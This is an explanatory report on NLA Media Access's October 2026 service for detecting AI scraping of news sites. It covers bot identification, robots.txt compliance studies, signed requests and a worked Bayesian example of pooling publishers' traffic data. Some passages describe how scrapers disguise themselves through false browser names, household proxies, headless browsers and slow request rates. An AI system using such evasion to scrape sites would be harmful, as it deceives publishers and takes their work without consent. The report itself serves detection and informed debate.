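# NLA Media Access's free service for detecting AI scraping of news sites

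## What NLA Media Access launched, and the background to it

The Collective Intelligence Advisory Service is a free service that helps publishers find out who is scraping their websites, or automatically copying content from them. NLA Media Access (NLA), the publisher-owned body that licenses copying of UK newspapers, magazines and news websites, launched the service in October 2026. Participating publishers share data about their website traffic, and NLA checks the combined data for signs of scraping. The organisations it identifies must then choose between buying a licence and going to court.

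In *Free AI-scraping detection service to help publishers sign or sue*, Brooker (2026) reported the launch on 29 October for Press Gazette, which covers the British news industry. She writes that the service analyses participants' website data for activity that "may indicate" copying without permission. The cautious wording is appropriate, because such an analysis produces only a lead, and somebody still has to identify the company responsible and build a case. Publishers can then seek a licensing deal with that company or take legal action with NLA's support.

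Henry Jones, NLA's chief executive, said licences might bring publishers "significant" revenue in the long term. He also said that NLA would advise publishers on the trends it found in their combined data, and that anyone who made money from their content without permission "must legitimise their activity or face the consequences".

Jones drew a comparison with Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which had planned new terms that would in effect let it scrape any publisher with an account on one of those platforms. Publishing bodies from several countries objected together, and Meta "immediately climbed down and delayed", in Jones's words, pledging to consult first. He argued that a scraper that wrongs one publisher might get away with it, but one that wrongs 14,000 titles would have to deal with NLA. The comparison works better for bargaining power than for detection, because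 Meta is an identifiable company and publishers could read its terms. *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief* (Brooker, 2026) shows that the dispute was continuing on 4 November, by which time the trade body for UK news publishers was asking the government to publicly back the competition regulator in its dealings with Meta.

By the end of April 2026, InPublishing's supplier profile *NLA Media Access* already stated that Text Tracker, NLA's older tool for finding republished articles and having them taken down, would expand that year "to include bot detection and advisory services".

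### NLA and its ordinary business

NLA Media Access was incorporated on 20 December 1994 as Newspaper Licensing Limited, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for NLA MEDIA ACCESS LIMITED (03003569)*. It became the Newspaper Licensing Agency in June 1995 and took its present name in June 2013, by which time it also licensed magazines. But NLA dates its start to 1996, when it opened for business. The Independent's *Academics name their price*, a news story from that year, describes an industry body that had started in January to collect fees for photocopying.

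The number of founders also varies between sources. The InPublishing profile gives seven national newspaper companies, while NLA Media Access' *About the NLA*, from about 2013, gives eight. Eight is almost certainly right, because a 2011 news report, *News aggregator loses online copyright appeal*, also gives eight national groups as the owners, and the number fell to seven only after Trinity Mirror, now Reach, bought the newspapers of another shareholder, Northern & Shell. The figure in the later InPublishing profile seems to be the current number of owners, not the number in 1996.

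NLA is a collecting society, known in the regulations as a collective management organisation. The government's guidance, *Licensing bodies and collective management organisations*, describes how these organisations work. Rights holders join as members and instruct the organisation to license their works. It sells users a single "blanket" licence that covers all its members, deducts an administrative charge from the fee and distributes the rest as royalties. The members typically own and control it, and it typically makes no profit. The Intellectual Property Office, a government agency, monitors whether such bodies follow the regulations.

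A body that licenses nearly a whole industry's output could abuse its position, so the law puts a check on its prices. Anyone who needs a licence can ask the Copyright Tribunal to rule on whether the terms are reasonable. Proudman (2010) explained in the High Court judgment in *The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd v Meltwater Holding BV* that the licensing body cannot refer its own terms, and that the Tribunal must ensure a scheme does not discriminate unreasonably between licensees. An AI company that buys a licence under an NLA scheme would have the same right to go to the Tribunal as a cuttings agency.

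NLA's licensing began with cuttings agencies, which clipped newspaper articles and sent photocopies to clients who wanted to know what the press had written about them. Before NLA existed, each agency or company had to agree charges with each publisher. According to NLA, this was slow and left nobody sure of the going rate. NLA initially offered to charge 2p a copy or a fee based on a partial audit of a customer's cuttings files. A group representing British academics objected, threatening to bill newspapers for any advice its members gave to journalists.

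The customers are much the same today, though most of the copying is now digital. They include:

- media monitoring firms, the successors to the cuttings agencies, which search the news for mentions of their clients;
- public relations agencies, which pass coverage on to the companies they represent;
- ordinary businesses and public bodies whose staff copy articles for one another.

According to the government's page on the *NLA Media Access Limited web end user licence*, a client of a monitoring firm generally needs its own licence, in addition to the firm's, to receive alerts and links to online articles. NLA Media Access' *Price List Newspapers & Magazines* (2026) lists a basic newspaper fee of £269 for the smallest firms and £5,839 for those with 25,001 to 50,000 staff, with higher fees for larger firms.

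NLA Media Access's 2024 home page, *Rights licensing and content distribution*, puts the number of licensed organisations at over 200,000. Far fewer pay directly. In *Publishing's untapped resource*, a profile from about 2020, Evelegh counts just over 10,000 paying companies. The numbers probably differ because one licence can cover many organisations. In 2009, some 8,300 licensees represented more than 150,000 organisations.

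In total, rights holders receive over £50m a year, according to the InPublishing profile, up from just over £40m in 2019. Spread evenly over the 14,000 brands that NLA represents, £50m would be about £3,600 each, though nothing suggests that the split is even. The same profile puts UK publishers' yearly spending on journalism at more than £1bn, so NLA's payments are useful but small compared with that spending. NLA pays out whatever remains after its costs, so unless the free service has outside funding, publishers as a group are paying for it, including those that do not take part.

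NLA's usual way of finding customers shows why it would want a detection service. Evelegh describes a telesales team in Tunbridge Wells that phones companies and asks, "Do you copy or reproduce content?" A company that answers no has to sign an agreement saying so. This works well with companies that NLA can contact and that have a reputation to protect, but NLA can't phone a scraper that hides its identity.

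### Scraping before AI

NLA was arguing about scraping long before AI companies began doing it on a large scale. In the 2000s, monitoring firms moved from paper to software that searched news websites. NLA introduced a licence for these firms in 2009 and one for their clients in 2010. Meltwater, one of the largest of the firms, said it needed no licence. Proudman noted in her judgment that the publishers strongly resented a company making millions from activities including "scraping" their sites.

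The courts ruled on whether Meltwater's clients needed a licence to receive its results, not on scraping. Another judge had paused NLA's claim against Meltwater itself because the company had agreed to take a licence, on whatever terms the Tribunal found reasonable, whether or not the law required one. The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that the clients did need a licence. The Supreme Court in 2013 and the EU's Court of Justice in 2014 disagreed on the central point, holding that people do not need permission to read an article on screen.

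NLA was still critical of such companies in 2013. Newspaper Licensing Agency's *Text Mining and Newspaper Content* (2013), a set of slides, argued that text mining (using software to find patterns in large bodies of text) is copying, because a computer has to copy every word on every page before it can index any of them. The slides also complained that media monitoring businesses had "a very poor compliance record". NLA had a commercial interest in this argument, because it sold access to its own database of articles, eClips, which the slides valued at £5m to £7m a year, and a monitoring firm that scraped the web had less reason to buy it. NLA has a similar interest now, since every scraper it identifies is a possible licensee.

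Scraping therefore includes much more than AI scraping. Search engines copy pages to index them, and most publishers want them to. Fraudsters also copy pages. In Press Gazette's *NLA Media Access* (2021), which was sponsored content, NLA complained of fake news sites that scrape and republish real articles every day, and Evelegh mentions a website in Panama that had copied the entire output of a British travel magazine. So proving that a site was scraped doesn't prove that an AI company did it.

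### Requests, server logs and robots.txt

When someone opens an article, their browser sends a request to the publisher's server, the computer that supplies the site's pages. The request contains the page's address and a short line of text in which the browser identifies itself, for example as a version of Chrome running on Windows. It comes from a network address, a number that tells the server where to send the page.

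A bot is a program that does the same without a person reading the result. It requests a page, stores it, picks out the links and requests those next. It can work through years of archives this way. The requests a server receives from a bot need not differ from those it receives from a reader, and it answers both.

The site's server log records the time of each request, the page requested, the network address and the name that the software gave. An entry might show a request at 02:14 for a 2019 court report, from a certain address and under the name Chrome. The time and page are reliable because the server records them itself, but the software's programmer can choose any name. The network address is where the server sent its reply, though it may belong to an intermediary that passes pages on to somebody else. The entry doesn't record the purpose of the visit.

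Publishers can post instructions for bots in robots.txt, a plain text file kept at a standard location on a site. It lists bots by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. A bot that ignores the file can still fetch the pages, so robots.txt is mainly useful with operators who already intended to behave well. It also relies on bots identifying themselves accurately, because a publisher can ask a particular company's bot to stay away only if the bot uses its real name.

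### What AI companies do with the pages, and who fetches them

AI developers use news articles mainly for training and grounding. In training, a developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The model can then work without going back to the articles. Grounding happens when someone asks a finished system a question. The system fetches current web pages and bases its answer on them, so a chatbot can discuss this morning's news even though its training ended months ago.

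Training and grounding affect publishers differently. A developer can train on a copy it obtained once, possibly years ago or from someone else. Grounding requires fresh pages repeatedly, and the answer may mean the reader doesn't visit the site the facts came from. Akamai has told publishers that AI "fetchers", the bots that retrieve pages on demand, are a more immediate risk than training bots. Akamai sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the reasoning is sound enough. Grounding also looks like the better prospect for a licence, because customers who need current news will need it continually.

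AI developers may get articles from third-party scrapers, which collect pages from many sites and supply them to others, sometimes through a broker, rather than fetching the articles themselves. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, cites an estimate that these scrapers and brokers form a $1bn industry. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a media consultant, Matthew Scott Goldstein, who relied on another firm's data. Tobitt also reports that some of the bots pose as human visitors, while others use the name of a trusted bot such as Google's, which most sites want to let in.

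Attribution, or establishing who is responsible, means finding out both who runs the bot and who uses what it collected. A publisher's own server has no record of who uses the material, because the sale takes place elsewhere. Press Gazette introduced its story on the launch by saying that pooling data across publishers makes it easier to prove what is a bot. That may well be true, but publishers would still need to find out who runs the bot and who uses the material.

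Tobitt reports a finding by Fastly, a cloud network company, that bots account for 49% of website traffic and that 99% of the bot traffic is "unwanted or unverifiable". The second figure is not a measure of illicit scraping, because "unverifiable" covers every bot whose identity Fastly could not confirm, including harmless ones. It does show that sites can seldom be sure whose bots are visiting them.

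Legislators are also trying to make bots identify themselves. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, is working with the News Media Association on an Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, which would require anyone whose bot takes content from a website to disclose who they are and how they will use it. Tobitt thought it unlikely to become law without the Government's backing. By June 2026, a New York bill against "stealth crawlers" had passed both houses and was waiting for the governor's signature. It would let a news organisation seek a subpoena requiring a service provider to identify a suspected scraper. UK publishers do not have the disclosure rule that Hinds wants, so for now they have to rely on detection to learn about the bots on their sites.

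Some of NLA's owners are also working on AI scraping through another group, so large publishers evidently do not expect NLA to solve the problem alone. Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, reported in November that the Daily Mail's parent company had joined the board of SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), where the Financial Times and the owners of the Guardian and the Telegraph already had seats. All four groups were among NLA's founding shareholders. The BBC, Sky News and the Associated Press are also on the SPUR board.

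### What NLA has not made public

NLA has not published a description of its detection method. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how often it would mistake a human reader or a permitted bot for a scraper, or how it identifies the company behind a suspicious pattern.

NLA has also not said how many publishers are taking part. Jones's figure of 14,000 is the number of titles NLA represents for licensing, not the number of websites sending in records. Around 2020, Evelegh broke down a smaller total into 7,000 newspapers (many of them presumably foreign), 1,500 magazines and only 4,000 websites. The rightsholders listed in NLA Media Access (2026) range from Bloomberg and BBC News to Blog Preston, a community interest company. A small publisher like Blog Preston probably has the most to gain from free analysis, since it is unlikely to employ anyone to study its traffic, but its records would add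 much less to the pool than a national newspaper's.

"Website data" is also a loose term. It could mean server logs or the figures from audience-measurement software, which often runs in the reader's browser and so misses bots that don't run a page's scripts. NLA already has a technical connection to publishers' systems through Newsworthy, which it launched in November 2025 to sell readership figures for individual articles to public relations people. AOP's *Pioneering new data service to deliver industry first with earned media impact* describes Newsworthy as a platform that "plugs directly into publisher servers" and covers more than 500 brands. NLA may have reused those connections for the new service, but there is no public evidence that it did.

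The contract terms are missing too. A publisher thinking of joining would want to know how long NLA keeps its records and whether competitors can learn about its traffic from them. Its lawyers would also have questions, because logs contain readers' network addresses, which UK law can treat as personal data. The publisher would also want to know how NLA divides the money from a licence, including whether a publisher whose logs revealed the scraper gets more than one that contributed nothing.

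It is also unclear whether legal action "with NLA support" means that NLA would provide a file of evidence and some advice, or that it would pay for the case. In England the losing side generally has to pay much of the winner's costs as well as its own, so a local publisher could hardly risk taking a large technology company to court without knowing which kind of support NLA is offering.

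## What one news site's traffic records show

A publisher that suspects scraping usually looks first at its own server log. Some bots are easy to find because they identify themselves by name. Nearly all the remaining visitors identify themselves as ordinary browsers, but some of them are bots too. A single log entry is rarely enough to tell which, so publishers and the security companies they hire compare several signals.

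### Names and network addresses

The simplest way to identify a request from an AI system is by the name sent with it. ChatGPT fetches pages for its users under the name ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's Claude uses Claude-User. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI companies use their own names by setting up two websites and asking AI systems about the pages on them between September and November 2026. They put a tag in each page's address so they could tell which company had sent a request, whatever name it used. OpenAI and Anthropic used their own names, but requests from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, came under the name of an ordinary browser on a Mac.

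A bot's name in the log is good evidence that a bot visited, because a reader's browser would not send one, but it is weaker evidence of who runs the bot. In *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots*, Tobin (2026) quotes the French newspaper's chief technology officer on visitors who claim to be Google.

A publisher can check such a claim against the visitor's network address if the bot's operator publishes the ranges of addresses it uses. If a visitor calls itself Googlebot but comes from outside Google's ranges, the name is almost certainly false. If it comes from inside them, the name is probably true, because the server sends the page to that address and an impostor elsewhere would not receive it. This check is often unavailable. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, a set of slides on the BBC's experience, Needham and Craig (2025) complain that few operators publish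 their addresses and that most bots run on the big cloud providers, which rent computers to almost anyone.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tried a rougher version of the check on traffic to 36 websites at an American university. Where more than 90% of the visits under a bot's name came from one network, they treated visits from other networks as suspect. They found possible impostors of 18 bots. Of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name, 33 were suspect, and these came from more than 20 networks. The university was already filtering out impostors, so the true rate of attempts was probably higher. The method would also miss impostors who rented servers from the same cloud company as the real bot.

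A data-centre IP address can also cast doubt on a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome, since few people read newspapers from a data centre. But a scraper can send its requests through other people's connections, including household ones. Chen and colleagues traced xAI's requests to more than a thousand networks, and of the 100 requests they checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. To a publisher, the other 62 would have looked like a Mac browser on an ordinary connection, with nothing to suggest xAI.

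### Timing, scripts and fingerprints

People read irregularly, opening an article, spending a few minutes on it, and then leaving or following a link that interests them. A simple bot may request several pages a second all night, or go through an archive in date order. Tobitt's *AI bots bombard publisher websites with 'no meaningful value exchange'* reports an extreme case from August 2025, when bots made 1.6 million requests in one day, or about 18 a second, to Trusted Reviews, a British product review site, and knocked it offline several times.

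Speed is a poor guide in less extreme cases. An office or a mobile network can put hundreds of people behind one address, which then looks like a single very fast reader. Some bots also send few requests. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic typically sent one request for each question a user asked. Without the declared name, such a visit would look like a person following a link to one article.

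Another test is whether the visitor runs the page's scripts, the small programs that show adverts, count readers or load comments. A simple bot takes the text without running them. A request that appears in the server log but not in the audience-measurement figures may come from a bot, or from a reader with an ad blocker. None of the AI services that Chen and colleagues tested could read text that appeared only after a script had run. But scrapers can use a headless browser, a real browser that a program controls and that runs without a screen. According to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), newer tools show up in logs as Chrome, load the adverts and solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

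Fingerprints are harder to fake. Before a browser requests a page over an encrypted connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, along with other technical settings. Chrome sends a different list from a common programming tool, so a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but sends the tool's list is using a false name. Scripts on the page can add the screen size, installed fonts and mouse movements to the fingerprint.

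An experiment by Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, shows how much all this can reveal in good conditions. They built a website with five small tasks, such as scrolling through a panel or finding a button that appears only under the mouse, and sent six AI agents, three conventional crawlers and human volunteers to it. They then trained software to identify the type of visitor from the timing of the requests, the connection settings, the technical details sent with each request and the behaviour on the page. It did so with 100% accuracy. With only the first three requests, it scored just above 60% on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

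A news site would probably do worse, because the agents in the experiment were not trying to hide and the software had examples of every kind of visitor it had to recognise. Visitors to an article also have little to do except scroll. The paper cites earlier work showing that different programs can share a connection fingerprint and that one program can imitate another's. A fingerprint that contradicts the declared name is therefore strong evidence of disguise, but a matching one proves little, because a scraper using headless Chrome can have a genuine Chrome fingerprint.

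Standard server logs contain almost none of this. A site has to collect fingerprints separately or get them from a company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, that sits between the site and its visitors. When a site uses such a company, the visitor's encrypted connection ends there, so the publisher's server may never receive the connection's settings. If publishers send NLA only ordinary logs, it will have little more than names, addresses and times to work with.

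### Signed requests

Even bot operators who want to identify themselves have no good way to prove who they are. Web Bot Auth is an attempt to fix this through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Unless someone has stolen the secret key, a valid signature proves that the request came from that operator.

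In slides for a July 2025 IETF session on the idea, the BBC explains why a publisher would want it. The BBC sells its content to other businesses and needs to cut off customers whose contracts have ended. It also hopes better control over access will bring new customers, because once it knows who owns a bot, it can try to sell to them.

A signature does not show what the operator will do with the page or who will buy it, and a disguised scraper won't sign its requests. Signing would help publishers find such scrapers only indirectly, because if most legitimate bots signed, publishers could set those aside and have fewer visitors to investigate. Until then, a missing signature is very weak evidence that a visitor is a disguised scraper.

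### How much of the traffic is bots

About a fifth of News UK's traffic over six months was non-human (Tobitt, 2026, *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months*). Tom Jackson, chief technology officer of News UK, which publishes The Times and The Sun, gave the figure in September. The company was blocking 6% of all traffic as malicious, or about a third of the bot traffic. The bots it let in presumably included those of search engines and paying customers, since its parent company has licensing deals with OpenAI and Meta. Jackson said attacks had been heavier before News UK installed new protection. Some scrapers may have given up since then, but others may now be disguised well enough to be counted as human readers.

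Needham and Craig reported a similar figure for the BBC. They estimated that bots made about 23% of requests to www.bbc.com in 2025, despite the site's attempts to keep them out through robots.txt, but said the scale was hard to assess because identification was so inaccurate.

Companies that handle traffic for many websites report higher shares of bot traffic. Fastly's figure was 49%. Cloudflare's passed 50% in June 2026, and IBM's *The web's top user?* puts it at 57.6%. Yet TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) gives 35.5% for July to September.

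Much of that gap probably comes from what each counted. PPC Land describes Cloudflare's figure as a share of HTML traffic, meaning requests for the pages themselves. TechnologyChecker counted all web requests, including those for images, scripts and fonts. Suppose ten readers and ten simple bots each open an article that needs 79 other files to display properly. The readers' browsers make 800 requests and the bots make ten, so bots account for half of the page requests but only about 1% of all requests. Both shares are correct, but a publisher comparing its own share with Cloudflare's needs to know which requests its figure includes.

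Growth figures are even easier to misread. Fortune (2026) cites a report by HUMAN Security in which traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, and traffic from scrapers by 597%. Agent traffic could grow that much and still be tiny, for example by rising from one request in 100,000 to about 80. The same report attributes 67.5% of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers, so a site that counts only AI bots will get very different results from one that counts all bots. TechRadar's *Meta's AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* draws on DataDome, another security company, which found that agent traffic rose by 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's share of traffic on any particular news site can't be worked out from the nine billion requests in the headline.

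Much of the analysis in reports up to mid-2025 from TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, covered only bots that identify themselves. That leaves out the bots publishers most need help finding. TollBit's newest report, *The Bad Bots* (2026), covers the first half of 2026 and begins with scraping companies and the proxy networks that route their requests through other connections.

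Cloudflare, Fastly, DataDome, HUMAN Security and TollBit all sell protection against bots or ways to charge them, so high estimates of bot traffic are good for their business. Publishers also have an interest in high estimates. InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* includes the News Media Association's claim that bots have overtaken humans and that 99% of bot traffic is "unwanted or unverifiable". The 99% matches Fastly's finding, but Fastly found that bots made up just under half of traffic. The association seems to have combined measurements from two companies.

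These figures exclude any scraper that successfully passes for a person. They also don't measure how much anyone uses the articles. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of fetched pages, sometimes for a day or more, and use them to answer other people's questions. One request in a publisher's log may therefore contribute to thousands of answers. But xAI typically sent six requests for a single question.

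### Whether bots obey robots.txt

*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file use it to tell at least one AI crawler to stay away. If a crawler identifies itself, the publisher's log will show whether it obeyed.

Kim and colleagues carried out the most detailed test, using four versions of the file on one busy university site for two weeks each. The original allowed bots almost everywhere. The second asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third told most of them to visit only one section of the site, and the fourth told most of them to stay away entirely. They then worked out how often each type of bot complied, giving more weight to bots that visited more.

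| Type of bot | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers, which gather training material | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Crawlers for search marketing tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |

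The results for waiting overstate how well the bots complied, because many already left 30 seconds between pages and the researchers counted a single visit as compliance. The results for search engine crawlers are also a poor guide, because the two stricter files exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's, at the university's request. Of the bots in the table, the headless browsers most resemble disguised scrapers, and they ignored the ban almost completely.

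Compliance varied as much between companies as between types of bot. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied fully when the file disallowed them. PerplexityBot's compliance rate was 20%, and that of Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was 3%. Enze Liu and colleagues got a similar result in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which they later extended with measurements up to March 2025. They set up two small websites that banned AI crawlers and found that the big companies' crawlers generally obeyed, but Bytespider didn't.

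The 100% figure for AI assistants is now out of date, at least for OpenAI. It was based mainly on ChatGPT-User data from early 2025. That August, Trusted Reviews complained that ChatGPT-User was flooding the site with requests even though the site's robots.txt blocked that bot. An OpenAI executive replied that the file allowed a different OpenAI bot, OAI-SearchBot. The head of the company that owns the site said OAI-SearchBot was not driving the spike. OpenAI has since said that robots.txt "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person's question prompts each visit.

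The tests in autumn 2026 were consistent with that policy. Chen and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User and none that they could link to xAI, while Anthropic's fetcher had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers' robots.txt allowed all crawlers, so the tests did not show ChatGPT-User or xAI's fetcher breaking any rules, but a fetcher that never reads the file is unlikely to obey a ban in it.

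These findings cover only bots that identify themselves, mostly on sites that don't publish news. They still matter to a publisher preparing a complaint, because a log entry shows a breach only when compared with the robots.txt file in force at the time, so publishers need dated copies of that file. They should also allow for delay. In the university study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reliably checked the file at least once a week, so a bot that visits the day after a change may not have read the new version.

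### The shared training opt-out

A publisher that wants to refuse AI training through robots.txt has had to name each company's bot separately and add new ones as they appear. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a single signal that would cover them all. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months". Google's *Changelog* (2026) also records only an intention to support the signal. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027.

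The publisher adds rules to robots.txt under the name `__usage_ai-training` that list which parts of the site AI developers may or may not use for training. An existing rule addressed to all bots does not count, so a publisher that already bans every bot would still have to add the new lines (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). The proposal comes from Kevin Kelley of Anthropic and has no official status at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. Cooper thinks it may become the usual method anyway, because of the size of the companies behind it.

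The signal's meaning varies somewhat by company. At Google, it will also cover grounding in Gemini, the company's AI system (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft is offering separate choices for training and grounding (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). The proposal covers only training. Cooper considers the lack of an equivalent for search a notable omission, and the IETF group is still arguing over how to define grounding and similar uses. This is a serious gap for news publishers because grounding brings bots back for each day's articles.

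A publisher also can't use its log to check whether a company has kept this promise. A search company can legitimately fetch an article for its index, and the log entry will look the same whether or not the company later trains a model on the text. The publisher does gain a clear, dated refusal that the four companies have said they will respect, though third-party scrapers have made no such promise.

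### The patient scraper

A scraper can avoid most of these signals by working slowly. The BBC publishes about 80,000 news stories a year, or some 220 a day. A scraper that divided them among 50 household connections would request only four or five pages a day through each. If it used a real browser, its traffic in the BBC's log would look like that of 50 people reading a few stories a day.

Paywalled sites have a similar problem with their own customers. Le Monde has found that some scrapers take out a subscription in order to redistribute the articles. An account that opens 40 articles a day might belong to a scraper, a press officer or a keen retired reader. The publisher could ask or investigate, but if it just blocks the account, it may lose a paying customer. It might judge better if it knew whether the same visitor was also opening 40 articles a day at each of a dozen other newspapers,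 but its own records don't show that.

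## Traffic records pooled across publishers

Henry Jones explains the case for pooling with an example. As Brooker reports it, a visitor who appears to be on an iPhone and reads 400 Telegraph articles may just be a devoted reader. But if the same visitor also reads 300 articles on a title owned by Newsquest, a regional newspaper group, and 200 on the Guardian, it is almost certainly a bot.

If one visitor read heavily on three newspapers' sites, each paper's own log would show only a keen reader. Comparing traffic data pooled from the publishers, such as server logs, would show that the three apparent readers were the same visitor.

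The period over which articles are counted also matters. A person who reads 400 articles in a year reads about one a day, but 400 in an afternoon would look suspicious to the Telegraph even without the Guardian's records. Pooling is most useful between these extremes, when each newspaper's count is high but still believable.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability, shows how much each newspaper's record adds. It starts with the odds that a visitor is a scraper before anyone looks at what it has read. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of the share of scrapers that fit the evidence to the share of human readers who fit it.

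The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that 1 visitor in 1,000 is a scraper, and that half of scrapers reach each of the three reading counts. Among human readers, 1 in 1,000 reaches the Telegraph count, 1 in 500 the Newsquest count and 1 in 100 the Guardian count. The odds start at 1 to 999. The Telegraph count multiplies them by 500 (a half divided by a thousandth), which brings them to about 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The Newsquest count multiplies the odds by another 250, and the Guardian count by another 50. For a million visitors, the calculation looks like this:

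| Visitors who reach | Scrapers | Human readers | Probability that such a visitor is a scraper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular count | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| The Telegraph count | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| The Telegraph and Newsquest counts | 250 | 2 | 99.2% |
| All three counts | 125 | 0.02 | 99.98% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding Newsquest. If the real numbers were similar, NLA would need only a few large publishers, not 14,000 titles, for the method to work. Adding more publishers would mainly help NLA find scrapers that visit only some sites.

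The strict test also misses most scrapers, since only 125 of the 1,000 reach all three counts. Requiring at least two of the three would find 500 scrapers and wrongly flag about 32 people, so 94% of the flagged visitors would be scrapers. That might be accurate enough for a list of suspects that someone will check, but not for accusing a visitor of scraping.

Nobody knows what share of visitors are scrapers. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, told Digiday that there was no great data on how common third-party scrapers are, partly because their bots avoid easy detection. The News UK figures that Tobitt reported, with a fifth of traffic non-human and 6% blocked, don't show the share either, because they measure traffic and one scraper can produce as much of it as thousands of readers.

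Pooling makes the starting guess less important. If only 1 visitor in 100,000 were a scraper, the Telegraph count alone would give a probability of 0.5%, but the three counts together would still give 98%.

One of the calculation's weaker assumptions is that a person's reading at each newspaper is unrelated to their reading at the others. People who read a lot of news often read it in several places, and press officers and journalists do so for work. If 1 in 20 of the Telegraph's heaviest readers also reached the Newsquest count, and 1 in 5 of those reached the Guardian count, about ten people would pass the full test along with the 125 scrapers. The probability that a flagged visitor is a scraper would then be 93%. A flag would still be a good lead, but about one flagged visitor in 14 would be a person.

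A test can also produce false positives by wrongly identifying permitted bots as scrapers. A licensed media monitoring firm, for example, has good reason to collect articles from the Telegraph, Newsquest and the Guardian. NLA should be able to recognise many of these firms because it licenses them. It may not know about a publisher's private deal with a search engine or an AI company, so it would have to ask publishers about these.

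### Why false positives matter so much

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. It begins with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

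He then imagined a small computer network that produced a million records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a system caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the system caught every intrusion. NLA would similarly gain more from flagging fewer ordinary readers by mistake than from catching a few more scrapers.

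Existing bot detectors wrongly flag too many real users to be used alone for this purpose. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes a detector that looks for contradictions in a visitor's technical details, such as a claimed device that doesn't match the other settings. It correctly passed 96.84% of real users and wrongly flagged the other 3.16%. Among the million visitors in the illustration, it would flag more than 31,000 people and at most 1,000 scrapers. Counts of how much each visitor read across several newspapers could reduce the 31,000 considerably, if those visitors really were separate people.

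### One address with many readers

The calculation so far treats each apparent visitor as one person or one scraper, but the users of an office or mobile network may share a single network address.

If 1% of the million apparent visitors were shared addresses, and 30% of those showed all three reading counts, 3,000 shared addresses would be flagged alongside the 125 scrapers. The probability that a flagged visitor was a scraper would then fall from 99.98% to about 4%. Adding a fourth newspaper would reduce the number of coincidental matches but would hardly help with shared addresses, because an address used by a thousand people probably has plenty of Times readers as well.

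Jones's choice of an iPhone makes this problem worse. Phones often use mobile networks, and iPhones with the same software version typically send the same browser name. An analyst who treated every request with the same address and browser name as one visitor could therefore mistake hundreds of commuters for one very active reader.

Software can recognise many shared addresses. *One IP address, many users* describes how Giotsas and Fayed did this at Cloudflare. They gathered more than 200,000 addresses that internet providers share among customers, 180,000 that belong to proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), and nearly 900,000 that each serve one subscriber. They used a sample of web traffic to train software to tell these groups apart. The best clue was how varied the traffic from an address was. Thousands of people sharing an address use many kinds of browser and visit unrelated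 websites, while an automated scanner can send just as many requests that all look alike.

The software was right 98% of the time. If NLA could set aside 98% of the shared addresses in the illustration and keep all the scrapers, 60 shared addresses would remain with the 125 scrapers, and the probability would rise back to about 68%. NLA probably couldn't do quite as well, because Cloudflare handles traffic for a huge range of websites, whereas a group of newspapers would see only what people do on news sites. Also, the software's errors were mainly proxies misclassified as addresses shared by an internet provider, especially where ordinary broadband customers had neighbouring addresses. Similar errors would lead NLA to set aside some of the scrapers it most wanted to find.

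### Linking one visitor across several sites

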